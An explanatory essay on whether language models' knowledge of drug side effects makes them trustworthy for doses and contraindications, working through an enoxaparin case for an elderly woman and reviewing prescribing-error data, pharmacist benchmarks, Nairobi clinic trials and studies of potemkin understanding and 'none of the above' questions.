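# Whether a language model that knows a drug's side effects can be trusted with doses and contraindications

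## What a dosing decision needs beyond knowledge of the drug

Doctors, pharmacists and patients ask language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about medicines, and the models can often correctly describe what a drug does and what harm it can cause. Stating such general facts without a particular patient in mind is *recall*, and using them to decide what a particular person should or should not take is *application*. Most people take a pharmacist's good recall as a sign of good application. It is less clear whether they can do the same with a model, because a dosing decision depends on much besides facts about the drug.

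### One patient, two doses

Suppose an 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg has a clot in a deep vein of her leg. Her doctor wants to treat it with enoxaparin, an injected drug that slows clotting. Her serum creatinine is 1.4 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove, so its level in the blood rises as the kidneys weaken.

A model can correctly state that enoxaparin causes bleeding and lowers the count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Both are *side effects*, unwanted effects that a drug can cause ("adverse reactions" in official documents). They are at the top of the list of common reactions in the current US drug label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection* (2026). A drug label is the official prescribing document, approved by a regulator. It also gives the drug's *indications*, the conditions it is approved to treat, which for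 enoxaparin include a clot in a deep vein. Knowing that the drug fits the disease and what side effects it can cause is not enough to determine how much to inject.

The label's usual dose for such a clot is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, which for her is 50 mg twice a day. When creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys clear the blood, is below 30 mL/min, the dose drops to 1 mg per kilogram once a day because the drug accumulates. According to NDCList's *Lovenox Injection*, a copy of the brand-name label, patients below that threshold had on average 65% more exposure to the drug after repeated daily doses of 40 mg.

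Prescribers usually estimate clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula of 1976:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), × 0.85 for a woman

(140 − 80) × 50 / (72 × 1.4) × 0.85 ≈ 25 mL/min

That is below 30, so the dose is 50 mg once a day.

Her laboratory report would probably show a different number. Laboratories routinely report an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which is an estimate of how much fluid the kidneys filter, scaled to a standard body surface of 1.73 m². NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, from the US government's kidney institute, gives the 2021 version of the equation, CKD-EPI. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 it runs:

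eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.7)⁻¹·² × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.012

142 × (1.4 / 0.7)⁻¹·² × 0.9938⁸⁰ × 1.012 ≈ 38 mL/min/1.73 m²

That is above 30, so the dose would be 50 mg twice a day. The daily amount of drug has doubled, although the blood sample is the same. A model that compared the report's 38 with the label's 30 would have said nothing untrue about enoxaparin, but it would still have made a *false approval* by accepting a dose that the rules forbid.

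### Which estimate the rule means

Part of the gap comes from body size. Cockcroft–Gault includes her weight, while the laboratory's eGFR is scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 m². To correct for this, the eGFR is multiplied by her own surface area and divided by 1.73. That requires her height, which nobody has supplied. At 155 cm, her surface area would be about 1.47 m² and her eGFR would drop from 38 to about 32, still above the threshold of 30. She would have to be shorter than about 140 cm for the corrected figure to fall below 30. The rest of the gap comes largely from age. Between ages 40 and 80, with weight and creatinine unchanged, Cockcroft–Gault falls by 40% and CKD-EPI by about 22%.

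Experts disagree about which estimate of kidney function a prescriber should use. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) published a consensus in which five US pharmacy organizations backed a move from Cockcroft–Gault to the 2021 eGFR, corrected for body surface, for decisions about medicines in adults. They have a strong case against Cockcroft–Gault, which rests on data from 249 white men and whose 15% reduction for women was an estimate. Pharmacists also disagree about which weight to put into the old formula. Foster, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Race-Agnostic eGFR for Medication-Related Decisions*, work through the case of a 62-year-old woman with obesity who needs dabigatran, another drug against clots, whose dose also changes at 30. The formula gives 29 with her ideal weight, which would halve her dose, and 38 with an adjusted weight. Her corrected eGFR is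 41, which is also above the threshold.

The UK regulator disagrees for patients like the 80-year-old. MHRA's *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment* (October 2019) accepts eGFR for most drugs and most adults of average build, but calls for Cockcroft–Gault for patients aged 75 and over. It also calls for Cockcroft–Gault for drugs that leave the body mainly through the kidneys and have a *narrow safety margin*, meaning that the effective dose is close to the harmful one. The regulator describes an elderly patient whose doctor used eGFR to set the starting dose of an oral anticoagulant. The patient had a serious bleed, and a later calculation of creatinine clearance showed that the dose had been too high.

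One report cannot show how often this happens, but larger studies suggest the same problem. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient*, a review, cites a cohort of 39,239 patients in which CKD-EPI gave a higher estimate of kidney function than Cockcroft–Gault in 17% and a lower one in 1%. Nearly all of these differences would favour a higher dose. Correcting eGFR for body surface area does not remove the problem in the very old. *Choice of Renal Function Estimator Influences Adverse Outcomes with Dabigatran Etexilate* calculated the dose that each equation would have produced for individual patients. With the corrected eGFR, the greatest mismatch was in people over 80, who would have received too much.

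The once-daily dose has better support for this woman. Enoxaparin is a low-molecular-weight heparin, and *UK prescribing practice of anticoagulants in patients with chronic kidney disease* notes that the makers of these drugs recommend Cockcroft–Gault because their trials used it. The evidence that the pharmacy organizations cite for better prediction of drug clearance comes from antibiotics. One of their objections to Cockcroft–Gault also supports the once-daily dose here. Laboratories have changed how they measure creatinine since the older dosing studies, and results are now about 12% lower on average, so today's Cockcroft–Gault figures run high. Roughly correcting for this by raising her creatinine to 1.6 lowers her clearance from 25 to 22.

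But too little enoxaparin is also risky, because the clot may grow. The National Kidney Foundation advises clinical judgment when the two estimates lead to different doses. For patients near a cut-off, NIDDK's *Determining Drug Dosing in Adults with Chronic Kidney Disease* suggests a further blood test for cystatin C, a protein that gives another measure of kidney function. The same guidance cites a 2009 simulation in which the choice of equation made little difference to the dose for most patients and most drugs. That doesn't help with this patient, and a model could pass a test made up of average patients without ever facing a case like this one.

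### When a side effect becomes a contraindication

Enoxaparin is a form of heparin. Suppose that two months ago, in another hospital, this woman received heparin and her doctors diagnosed heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. In this immune reaction, antibodies activate the platelets, so the platelet count drops while new clots form. The reaction can lead to the loss of a limb or death.

A *contraindication* is a condition or circumstance in which a prescriber should not give a drug because the risk outweighs the benefit. The label has five for enoxaparin:

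- active major bleeding
- immune-mediated heparin-induced thrombocytopenia within the past 100 days, or antibodies still in the blood
- known hypersensitivity to enoxaparin
- known hypersensitivity to heparin or pork products
- known hypersensitivity to benzyl alcohol, which only the multiple-dose vial contains

Two months is about 60 days. She must not have the drug, so 50 mg once a day and 50 mg twice a day are both wrong, and the argument over 25 and 38 no longer matters.

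The model had already listed "low platelets" as a side effect of enoxaparin. This is a modest risk across a population. In trials, 1.3% of patients on enoxaparin had a moderate fall in platelets, against 0.7% on placebo. But in her history, low platelets were an event with a cause and a date, and the label ties a prohibition to that event. To apply that prohibition, a model has to find the event in her record, recognize that enoxaparin is a heparin, and count the days since the event.

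The date of the reaction also determines whether the contraindication is *absolute*, meaning that no circumstance justifies the drug, or *relative*, meaning that a prescriber may still use it after weighing the particular case. If the reaction had happened five months ago, Sanofi-Aventis would allow enoxaparin only if no antibodies remained, and only after carefully assessing benefit and risk and considering non-heparin alternatives. Antibodies can persist for years, so she would still need to be tested for them.

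Other drugs can raise similar problems through an *interaction*, in which one medicine changes the effect or blood level of another. If she takes a platelet inhibitor for her heart, the label calls for extreme caution, because taking both drugs makes bleeding more likely. This is a warning, not a contraindication, so a model that refused every such combination would also be giving bad advice.

### The steps of the decision

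The case has seven steps. A mistake in any one can invalidate the rest, and only a few require recalling facts.

1. Find the relevant facts about the patient. Age, weight and creatinine are usually easy to find. The reaction to heparin may sit in a discharge letter from the other hospital. The site of the clot matters too, since the label allows treatment at home only when no clot has reached the lungs.

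2. Notice what is missing. The opening description of this woman left out her height, her other medicines and every fact needed to rule out the five contraindications. It did not mention whether her creatinine was stable, either. In a sudden kidney injury creatinine lags behind the damage, as *Evaluation of prophylactic dosages of Enoxaparin in non-surgical elderly patients* notes, and then both equations flatter the kidneys. The right response may be *abstention*, which means declining to decide or asking for more. Human professionals have the same option: the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service advises them to seek help when a case is complex or they have doubts.

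3. Select the rule. Enoxaparin has many doses. Patients having abdominal surgery get 40 mg once a day to prevent clots. Hospital patients with a clot may have 1.5 mg per kilogram once a day, but not if their clearance is below 30. There is even a reduced dose for people of 75 and over, 0.75 mg per kilogram, which looks made for this woman. It applies only to a type of heart attack.

4. Calculate. A slip here can hide. If a model left out the 0.85 for women, it would get 29.8 instead of 25 and still land on the correct dose. With a creatinine of 1.3 the same slip would turn 27 into 32 and double the dose. The result must also become something a nurse can inject: no ready-filled syringe holds 50 mg, so someone has to expel 0.1 mL from a 60 mg one.

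5. Weigh the competing risks. Under the European Medicines Agency's text for enoxaparin, the physician chooses between the once-daily and twice-daily regimens after assessing the patient's risk of clotting and her risk of bleeding. Bleeding on the full treatment dose was more common in older patients than in younger ones, and no formula balances that against the danger of a growing clot.

6. Order the changes safely. For a patient who can take enoxaparin, the label pairs it with warfarin, a tablet that takes days to work. The injections continue for at least five days and until a blood test shows that the warfarin has taken effect. A plan with both correct doses that stops the injections on day two leaves the patient unprotected.

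7. Arrange monitoring. The label calls for regular blood counts, and for stopping the drug if platelets fall below 100,000 per cubic millimeter. When the kidneys are weak, doctors can measure the drug's activity directly with an anti-factor Xa test, which would also help to settle a doubtful choice of dose. The two clotting tests that many hospitals run as routine, PT and aPTT, are not adequate for enoxaparin. A model that proposed them would be offering false comfort.

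A pharmacist does most of this in a *medication review*, a check of everything a patient takes to find problems and propose changes. The steps don't always come in this order. Here, once the history of heparin is found, the prescriber has to go back and choose another drug, which has its own label and kidney threshold.

### How a model learns drug facts, and how benchmarks test it

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in books, articles and web pages, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further on examples and graded answers so that it responds usefully to questions. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some products add retrieval, in which software fetches a document such as the drug label and gives it to the model with the question. Otherwise the model works only from its training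 and what the user types. Many documents list the side effects of enoxaparin in nearly the same words, but the model has to work out the right dose for this woman because none of them states it.

Researchers measure a language model's medical ability mostly with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. The well-known MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Other benchmarks require written answers, which doctors or a second model grade against a list of points.

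Many exam questions describe a patient, so a good score reflects more than recall. But the question writer has already done some of the seven steps by putting the relevant facts in a short paragraph and the right answer among the options. The model would not have to search for the 80-year-old's reaction to heparin if the question mentioned it. If the question left it out, the answer marked correct would usually be a dose rather than a request for her history.

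The answer key can also be a problem, because an examiner who followed the label in the usual way would mark 50 mg once a day as correct, while one who followed the 2026 consensus could defend 50 mg twice a day. If the score is a plain count of right answers, a model that confuses two rare side effects loses the same mark as one that approves enoxaparin 60 days after heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. A reader can't tell from a score of 95% which mistakes make up the other 5%, or whether anyone could have spotted them from the model's stated confidence. The second question depends on *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

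Does knowing a drug's side effects mean a model can be trusted with doses and contraindications? One answer is yes, for the best current models, because they now reason well enough about patients to turn that knowledge into sound decisions. Another is no, because recall is such a small part of the decision that even perfect recall leaves the risk of a dangerous dose unknown. The third is that a model can be trusted only with checks, such as the current label, a separate calculation and a pharmacist who can stop the order.

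## The case for trusting current models with medication decisions

Supporters of current models judge them against the people who make medication decisions now. They argue that the best models already make fewer mistakes, so keeping models away from patients also does harm. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models against hospital pharmacists in *Human-Level and Beyond* and wrote that the leading ones "often exceed the accuracy and stability of human experts". In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, written for OpenAI and a network of clinics in Nairobi, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that the worst bottleneck in health AI "is no longer better models" but the gap between what models can do and how clinics use them.

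Both groups still want a professional to make the final decision. Trusting a model on its own means drawing a stronger conclusion from their evidence than they do.

### The comparison with ordinary prescribing

The alternative to a model's advice is a doctor's, and doctors often make prescribing mistakes. *Prevalence, Nature, Severity and Risk Factors for Prescribing Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (Ashcroft, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) reports that pharmacists in 20 hospitals in north-west England checked 124,260 medication orders over seven days and found errors in 8.8% of them. Consultants, the most senior doctors, got 4.8% of their orders wrong, compared with 10.2% for doctors in their second year after medical school. Panels of clinicians and pharmacists judged 7.3% of the errors to be serious or potentially lethal, which works out at about one order in 150. *Prevalence and Causes of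 Prescribing Errors*, another study of British hospitals, gives a similar overall rate of 7.5%.

Family doctors do better, though not by a wide margin. Avery and colleagues examined 6,048 prescription items from English general practices. They found a prescribing or monitoring error in about one item in 20 and a severe error in about one in 550, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the work, *Investigating the prevalence and causes of prescribing errors in general practice*.

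Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, estimated that the NHS in England makes 237 million medication errors a year, of which 66 million could matter clinically. They put the cost of avoidable harm at about £98 million a year and linked it to 1,708 deaths. The death estimate is uncertain because its hospital part, 1,081 deaths to which an error contributed, comes from a study of 3,695 hospital stays in which a drug's harm played a part in 14 deaths. Even if the true figure is half as large, a tool that prevented a modest share of these errors would save lives.

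This is a good argument for comparing models with real doctors instead of perfect ones, but the totals make the comparison look more favourable to models than it is. Hospital Pharmacy Europe attributes 54.4% of the 237 million errors to administration, such as a nurse giving a dose late or not at all, and only 21.3% to prescribing. Most of the errors would remain even if a model chose every dose perfectly.

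The hospital figures also reflect an older way of working, since only three of the 20 hospitals used electronic prescribing at any stage. Missing doses or strengths made up 7.6% of the errors, and missing signatures another 1.9%. An electronic form can prevent both without AI. The most common error, at 28.5%, was leaving out a medicine the patient needed on admission. A model could help prevent this, but only with access to the patient's earlier records.

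A more basic problem with using 8.8% as the standard is that pharmacists found these errors during routine checks, when they could still have them corrected. Patients in those hospitals had both a doctor and a pharmacist, so an unchecked model would have to outperform the two together.

An overall error rate is also a poor measure of how often the worst errors occur. Ashcroft and colleagues' panels counted 120 orders for a drug that the patient's condition ruled out, or about 97 per 100,000 orders. Suppose a model made half as many errors as the doctors, 4,400 per 100,000 orders instead of 8,800, but one in ten of them was an order for a contraindicated drug. It would look twice as safe by overall error rate, but it would order 440 contraindicated drugs per 100,000 orders, compared with the doctors' 97.

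A small test can't rule out that a model occasionally orders a contraindicated drug. If a tester sees no such error in *n* ordinary orders, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 orders without an error. Testers can use fewer cases if they choose patients with contraindications, but then they are measuring how often the model misses a contraindication that is present, and they need the same figure for doctors for comparison.

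### Tests in which models outscored professionals

Yang and colleagues tested models and people on the same benchmark, RxBench. It covers prescription review, in which a pharmacist looks for problems in an order someone else wrote. Its 2,259 questions cover 14 kinds of error, including wrong doses, interactions and contraindicated drugs, such as aspirin for a patient with an active stomach ulcer. The reviewers who assembled it removed questions that needed only memorized facts, so it tests the application of knowledge better than a quiz on side effects would.

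For comparison, 27 pharmacists from three hospitals answered 100 of these questions in a two-hour exam without reference books. The team tested the models on the same questions in 2025.

| Type of question | Number | Best model | Pharmacists, average by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 51 | Grok-4: 94.1% | 83.3% to 90.2% |
| Several correct options | 10 | Qwen3-235B: 80% | 20.0% to 23.3% |
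| Written review | 39 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.431 out of 1 | 0.245 to 0.322 out of 1 |

The best model won in every format. In the first row, though, it beat the most senior pharmacists by two questions out of 51. The gap in the second row is very large, but it is based on only ten questions.

The written reviews are closest to a pharmacist's real work, because no list of options hints at what might be wrong. The model or pharmacist reads the patient's details and the prescription, names the type of error and proposes a correction. Naming the wrong type scores zero for the whole question. Otherwise, 40% of the mark is for the type and 60% is for how well the correction matches the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.431, but under such strict marking that doesn't mean it was wrong in 57% of cases, and the pharmacists scored lower. The average doesn't show whether the model lost marks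 for clumsy wording or for letting dangerous orders through.

The conditions also suited the models. Pharmacists at work can open the drug label, but in the exam they had to rely on memory, where models are strongest. The questions came from eight training textbooks for pharmacists, parts of which may have been in the models' training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that textbook cases may miss the variety of real practice. Textbook cases also come with the relevant facts already gathered, unlike the patient records used in a study of NHS medication reviews. So the result supports a narrower claim, that by 2025 the best models could spot errors in a tidy written case at least as well as pharmacists working from memory.

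The evidence from dose calculation is even clearer, though the test was much smaller. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine questions to 101 nurses who worked with children and to three models between June and August 2024. The nurses averaged 93.1%. GPT-4o and a version of Claude, which the paper calls 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others, got all nine right. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got six.

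One question concerned a 10 kg child whose doctor had ordered 10 mg/kg of dipyrone, a painkiller, from a bottle containing 1.25 g per 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg and the liquid contains 250 mg per ml, so the answer is 0.4 ml. Help with this arithmetic is useful, because 17% of the nurses got the hardest question wrong and a misplaced decimal point can give a child ten times the intended dose. But the doctor had already chosen the drug and the dose per kilogram, so the models did not have to judge whether dipyrone was safe for this child or whether 10 mg/kg was right. In the case of the 80-year-old woman and enoxaparin, the same calculation would convert 50 mg to the correct volume but would not show that she must not have the drug.

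Nine questions are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of everything a children's nurse has to calculate, a model that got more than a quarter of such questions wrong could still answer all nine correctly about one time in 20. Llama made three errors, so one model's result can't be generalized to all language models.

### What happened in Nairobi's clinics

Supporters also have evidence from real patients, which is rare in debates about medical AI. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship. In early 2025, Penda gave about half of its officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the notes as the officer types them and shows green when it finds no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red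 alert before continuing but can reject the advice.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved it. Officers with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which would mean about 29,000 a year across Penda's clinics. One officer wrote in a survey that it "acts like a consultant in the room". Another told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and that the tool prompted her to follow it up. She said she would otherwise have missed the infant's heart defect.

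A 13% reduction in treatment errors is worthwhile, but its value depends on how many errors there were to begin with. One error prevented per 13.9 visits is a drop of about 7 percentage points. If that is 13% of the original rate, the physicians must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it. Their broad definition of an error included poor advice to patients and missing follow-up plans, so most of these errors were probably not dangerous prescriptions. The physicians also agreed only modestly with one another about what counted as an error.

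The green ratings are more worrying for anyone who would let the model decide alone, because the physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final rating of the treatment was green. The rate was 68% when the final rating was red, so the ratings were informative. In one visit, an officer gave a patient in the first three months of pregnancy a drug that was contraindicated for her, and the tool did not suggest a safer one.

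Korom and colleagues found that 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better eight days after the visit, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients. How patients feel is also a poor guide to whether they got the right drug. Patients whose prescriptions the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medicines, perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

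*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomized trial in the same network, run between April and July 2025 and again using GPT-4o. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main measure, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits more often found the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. Antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever, one of the trial's few direct measures of drug choice, did not clearly differ between the groups.

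Some of the trial's results support trusting the model more than the officers did. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716. A supporter could fairly conclude that officers were wasting good advice. But the experts also judged 42 of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and because they reviewed only red alerts, they could not count the harmful prescriptions that received no red alert.

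The trial found no serious harm caused by the tool, and NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes it as safe. Agweyu and colleagues are more careful, noting in their discussion that the trial was too small to measure rare severe harm and that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would probably take more than 100,000 patients. The patients were also mostly young. Only 136 of the 9,347 in the main analysis were over 55, so the trial provides very little evidence about, for example, an 80-year-old with weak kidneys who takes a drug whose dose depends on kidney function.

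In both Nairobi studies, GPT-4o commented on a plan that an officer had already made after meeting the patient. The officer could reject a harmful suggestion and might still catch something the tool missed. A programme that lets software renew prescriptions without an officer, such as Utah's, lacks both protections, so the Nairobi results don't show that it is safe. The studies do give good reason to use a model as a second reader, at least in clinics like Penda's.

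### Newer models than the tests

All of these results come from models that are old by the standards of December 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it scored 0.230 on RxBench's written reviews, the second-lowest of the models that Yang and colleagues compared with pharmacists. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly twice as high. If a model ranked that low could reduce treatment errors in Nairobi, a supporter can reasonably expect more from a better one. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better.

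The pace of improvement gives this case some support. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored nearly as well as pharmacists on questions about medicines (8.77 points to 9.50) but far worse on reviewing prescriptions (5.23 to 9.90). A year later, the leading models outscored pharmacists on RxBench, though the two tests are too different to compare directly. OpenAI says its models' scores on HealthBench, its benchmark of health questions, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, which it released less than a year apart. Specialized training can also help. When Yang and colleagues further trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-ranking model, on about 2,500 prescription reviews, its score on the written questions rose by nearly 30%, which put it first overall.

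GPT-4's poor prescription reviews don't prove that a model of late 2026 would do as badly. Good results don't carry over to a new model either. When a hospital replaces one model with another, it doesn't know how often the new one makes errors with contraindications until somebody tests it, even if its general scores are much better. The hospital also may not be running the best model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because officers ignored advice that came too late, and the reasoning models that do better on hard health questions take longer to answer.

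Skills also improve unevenly. The GPT-4 family got between 75% and 80% right on RxBench's full set of single-answer multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o wrote worse reviews than the average pharmacist at every rank. Anyone judging by the multiple-choice score alone would have badly overestimated how well it could find an error without prompting.

The most impressive recent result is in diagnosis, which is a different skill again. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80% of a separate set of emergency cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Generalist doctors who could look things up correctly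 diagnosed 36% of the journal cases, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its improvement came from better underlying models.

This partly answers the complaint about exams that supply every relevant fact, because MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask and did so better than the doctors. The doctors were not specialists, however, and specialists or teams would usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The patients were simulated, so the study could not show whether anyone would have been healthier.

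More importantly, Microsoft tested diagnosis, where the need to ask questions is more obvious than it is in prescribing. A patient with unexplained symptoms clearly has to be asked more, and each answer narrows the search. An order of 50 mg of enoxaparin twice a day for a woman with a clot in her leg looks complete, and nothing in it prompts anyone to ask whether she was given heparin two months ago. A model that is good at asking questions might well ask, but it could diagnose the clot correctly without doing so.

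## The case against inferring safe decisions from accurate recall

Sceptics start with why people trust a pharmacist. She has passed an exam that covered only a small part of what she will meet at work, so trusting her takes two assumptions. The first is that she would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, which is an ordinary inference from a sample. The second is that someone who can answer such questions can usually do the job. This second assumption comes from long experience with people, who mostly learn facts about drugs while learning to use them.

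A model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of the rest right, just as a person should. But experience with people is no evidence that a model can use the facts it states. Models learn differently, so someone has to show that the link between stating facts and using them holds for models too.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this objection into a formal argument. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. Anyone's interpretation of the concept is then a function *f* that gives 1 to each example it accepts and 0 to each one it rejects. Call the correct interpretation *g*, and let H be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, so an examiner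 can find a small set of questions, a *keystone*, for which:

if *f* is in H and *f*(x) = *g*(x) for every question x in the keystone, then *f* = *g*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. The same questions are a valid test for models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. If models can also misunderstand in other ways, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still hold the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

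Enoxaparin is contraindicated within 100 days of heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. Suppose pharmacy students get this rule wrong in only two ways. Some forget the time limit, and others think the rule covers heparin but not enoxaparin. Two test patients would then catch both mistakes. One had the reaction five months ago and has no antibodies left, so the rule does not bar the drug. The other had it 60 days ago, so the rule does. A student who gets both right understands the rule. A model might get both right and still approve the drug for the second patient when the order uses the brand name Lovenox. Students are so unlikely to make that mistake that no examiner would test for it.

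Knowing a drug's side effects is even weaker evidence that a model can make safe dosing decisions. Mancoridis and colleagues distinguish concepts from single facts, such as the year Abraham Lincoln was born, which contain no rule to apply to new cases. "Enoxaparin can lower platelets" is closer to a single fact. Even for a human student, reciting it would not show that she could set a dose.

The team tested seven models for potemkin understanding, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and published the results in June 2025. The models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. They were then asked to apply the concepts by judging, producing and editing examples. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognized that they did not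 rhyme.

Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. When judging examples, the models were wrong about 28% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as 55% because they doubled the error rate so that 100% would correspond to guessing.

The team also asked models to judge examples they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time. In a further test, models wrote new questions on topics they had just answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. Even o3-mini's grades conflicted with its own earlier work about a third of the time.

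*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply. It also complains that the team did not give people the same tasks and that doubling the error rates made the models look worse. The post overcorrects by halving all three rates, but the team had doubled only the rate for judging examples. It still accepts that people would probably fail less often than the models did.

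The most serious of these criticisms is that the experiment had no human comparison. It shows that these models could often define a concept they could not reliably use, but not that this gap is wider than in people. It also did not test any medical concepts.

Mancoridis and colleagues tried a harder exam, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass the keystone. Models that passed did only modestly better afterwards. But the standard was strict, since a model had to get ten further questions right in a row, and one with a 90% chance on each would do that only about 35% of the time.

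### From one drug to a whole patient

Prescribing safely for a patient with many medicines also takes a long run of correct answers. A side-effect question starts with one drug and asks for a list. The answer is the same for every patient, and a list that leaves out a rare effect is still useful. A safety question starts with a patient and covers every combination that might matter to that patient. Someone with 10 drugs and 5 medical conditions needs:

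- 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 checks for interactions between two drugs
- 10 × 5 = 50 checks of a drug against a condition
- 10 checks of a dose against kidney function

If a medication review requires 105 checks and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁵, or about 35%. At 99.9% per check, the chance is about 90%. To complete 99% of such reviews without a mistake, the model could make only about one error in 10,000 checks.

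This calculation holds only if errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. A model that misreads the creatinine result may get several kidney doses wrong at once, then review the next patient perfectly. If the model is still right on 99% of checks overall, clustering could raise the share of perfect reviews from 35% to up to 99%. There would still be about one error per patient on average, but more of the errors would fall on the same patients.

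The calculation also assumes that every check is equally hard. Suppose only five of the 105 combinations are dangerous. A model that always clears the 100 harmless ones and catches each dangerous one 79% of the time is right on 99% of checks. But it would get all 105 right only 31% of the time, and all its errors would be missed dangers. A model that approved everything would be right on 95% of checks and miss all five dangerous combinations.

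None of this predicts how often a model would harm someone, because many errors are minor and nobody has shown that 99% is the right figure. The arithmetic also applies to pharmacists, who don't work through 105 questions either. They usually have software that flags interacting pairs, and they use experience to decide what to check more closely. The count also leaves out the 120 possible groups of three drugs, some of which are harmful together. For example, taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor for blood pressure together can injure the kidneys. A test of recall for each drug's side effects doesn't cover any of these combinations.

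### When the right option disappears

Some researchers test for this gap by changing an exam question without changing the medical facts in it. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" in March and April 2025. A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. A model that had worked out the original answer should have detected that it was missing from the options.

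All six models did worse. GPT-4o dropped from 85.3% to 48.5%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Two reasoning models dropped less, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns.

But people also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students averaged 61% on ordinary questions and 42% on these, a relative drop of about a third. The relative drop was 43% for GPT-4o, 17% for o3-mini and about 10% for DeepSeek-R1. The students and the models answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, depended on familiar options more than people do.

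A model may also do badly because it answers by picking the best option available. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes this explanation, and Tam and colleagues' tests of 28 models fit it fairly well. Scores typically dropped by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was correct, but changed little when it was one of the wrong options. The drop was smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate an answer before comparing it with the options.

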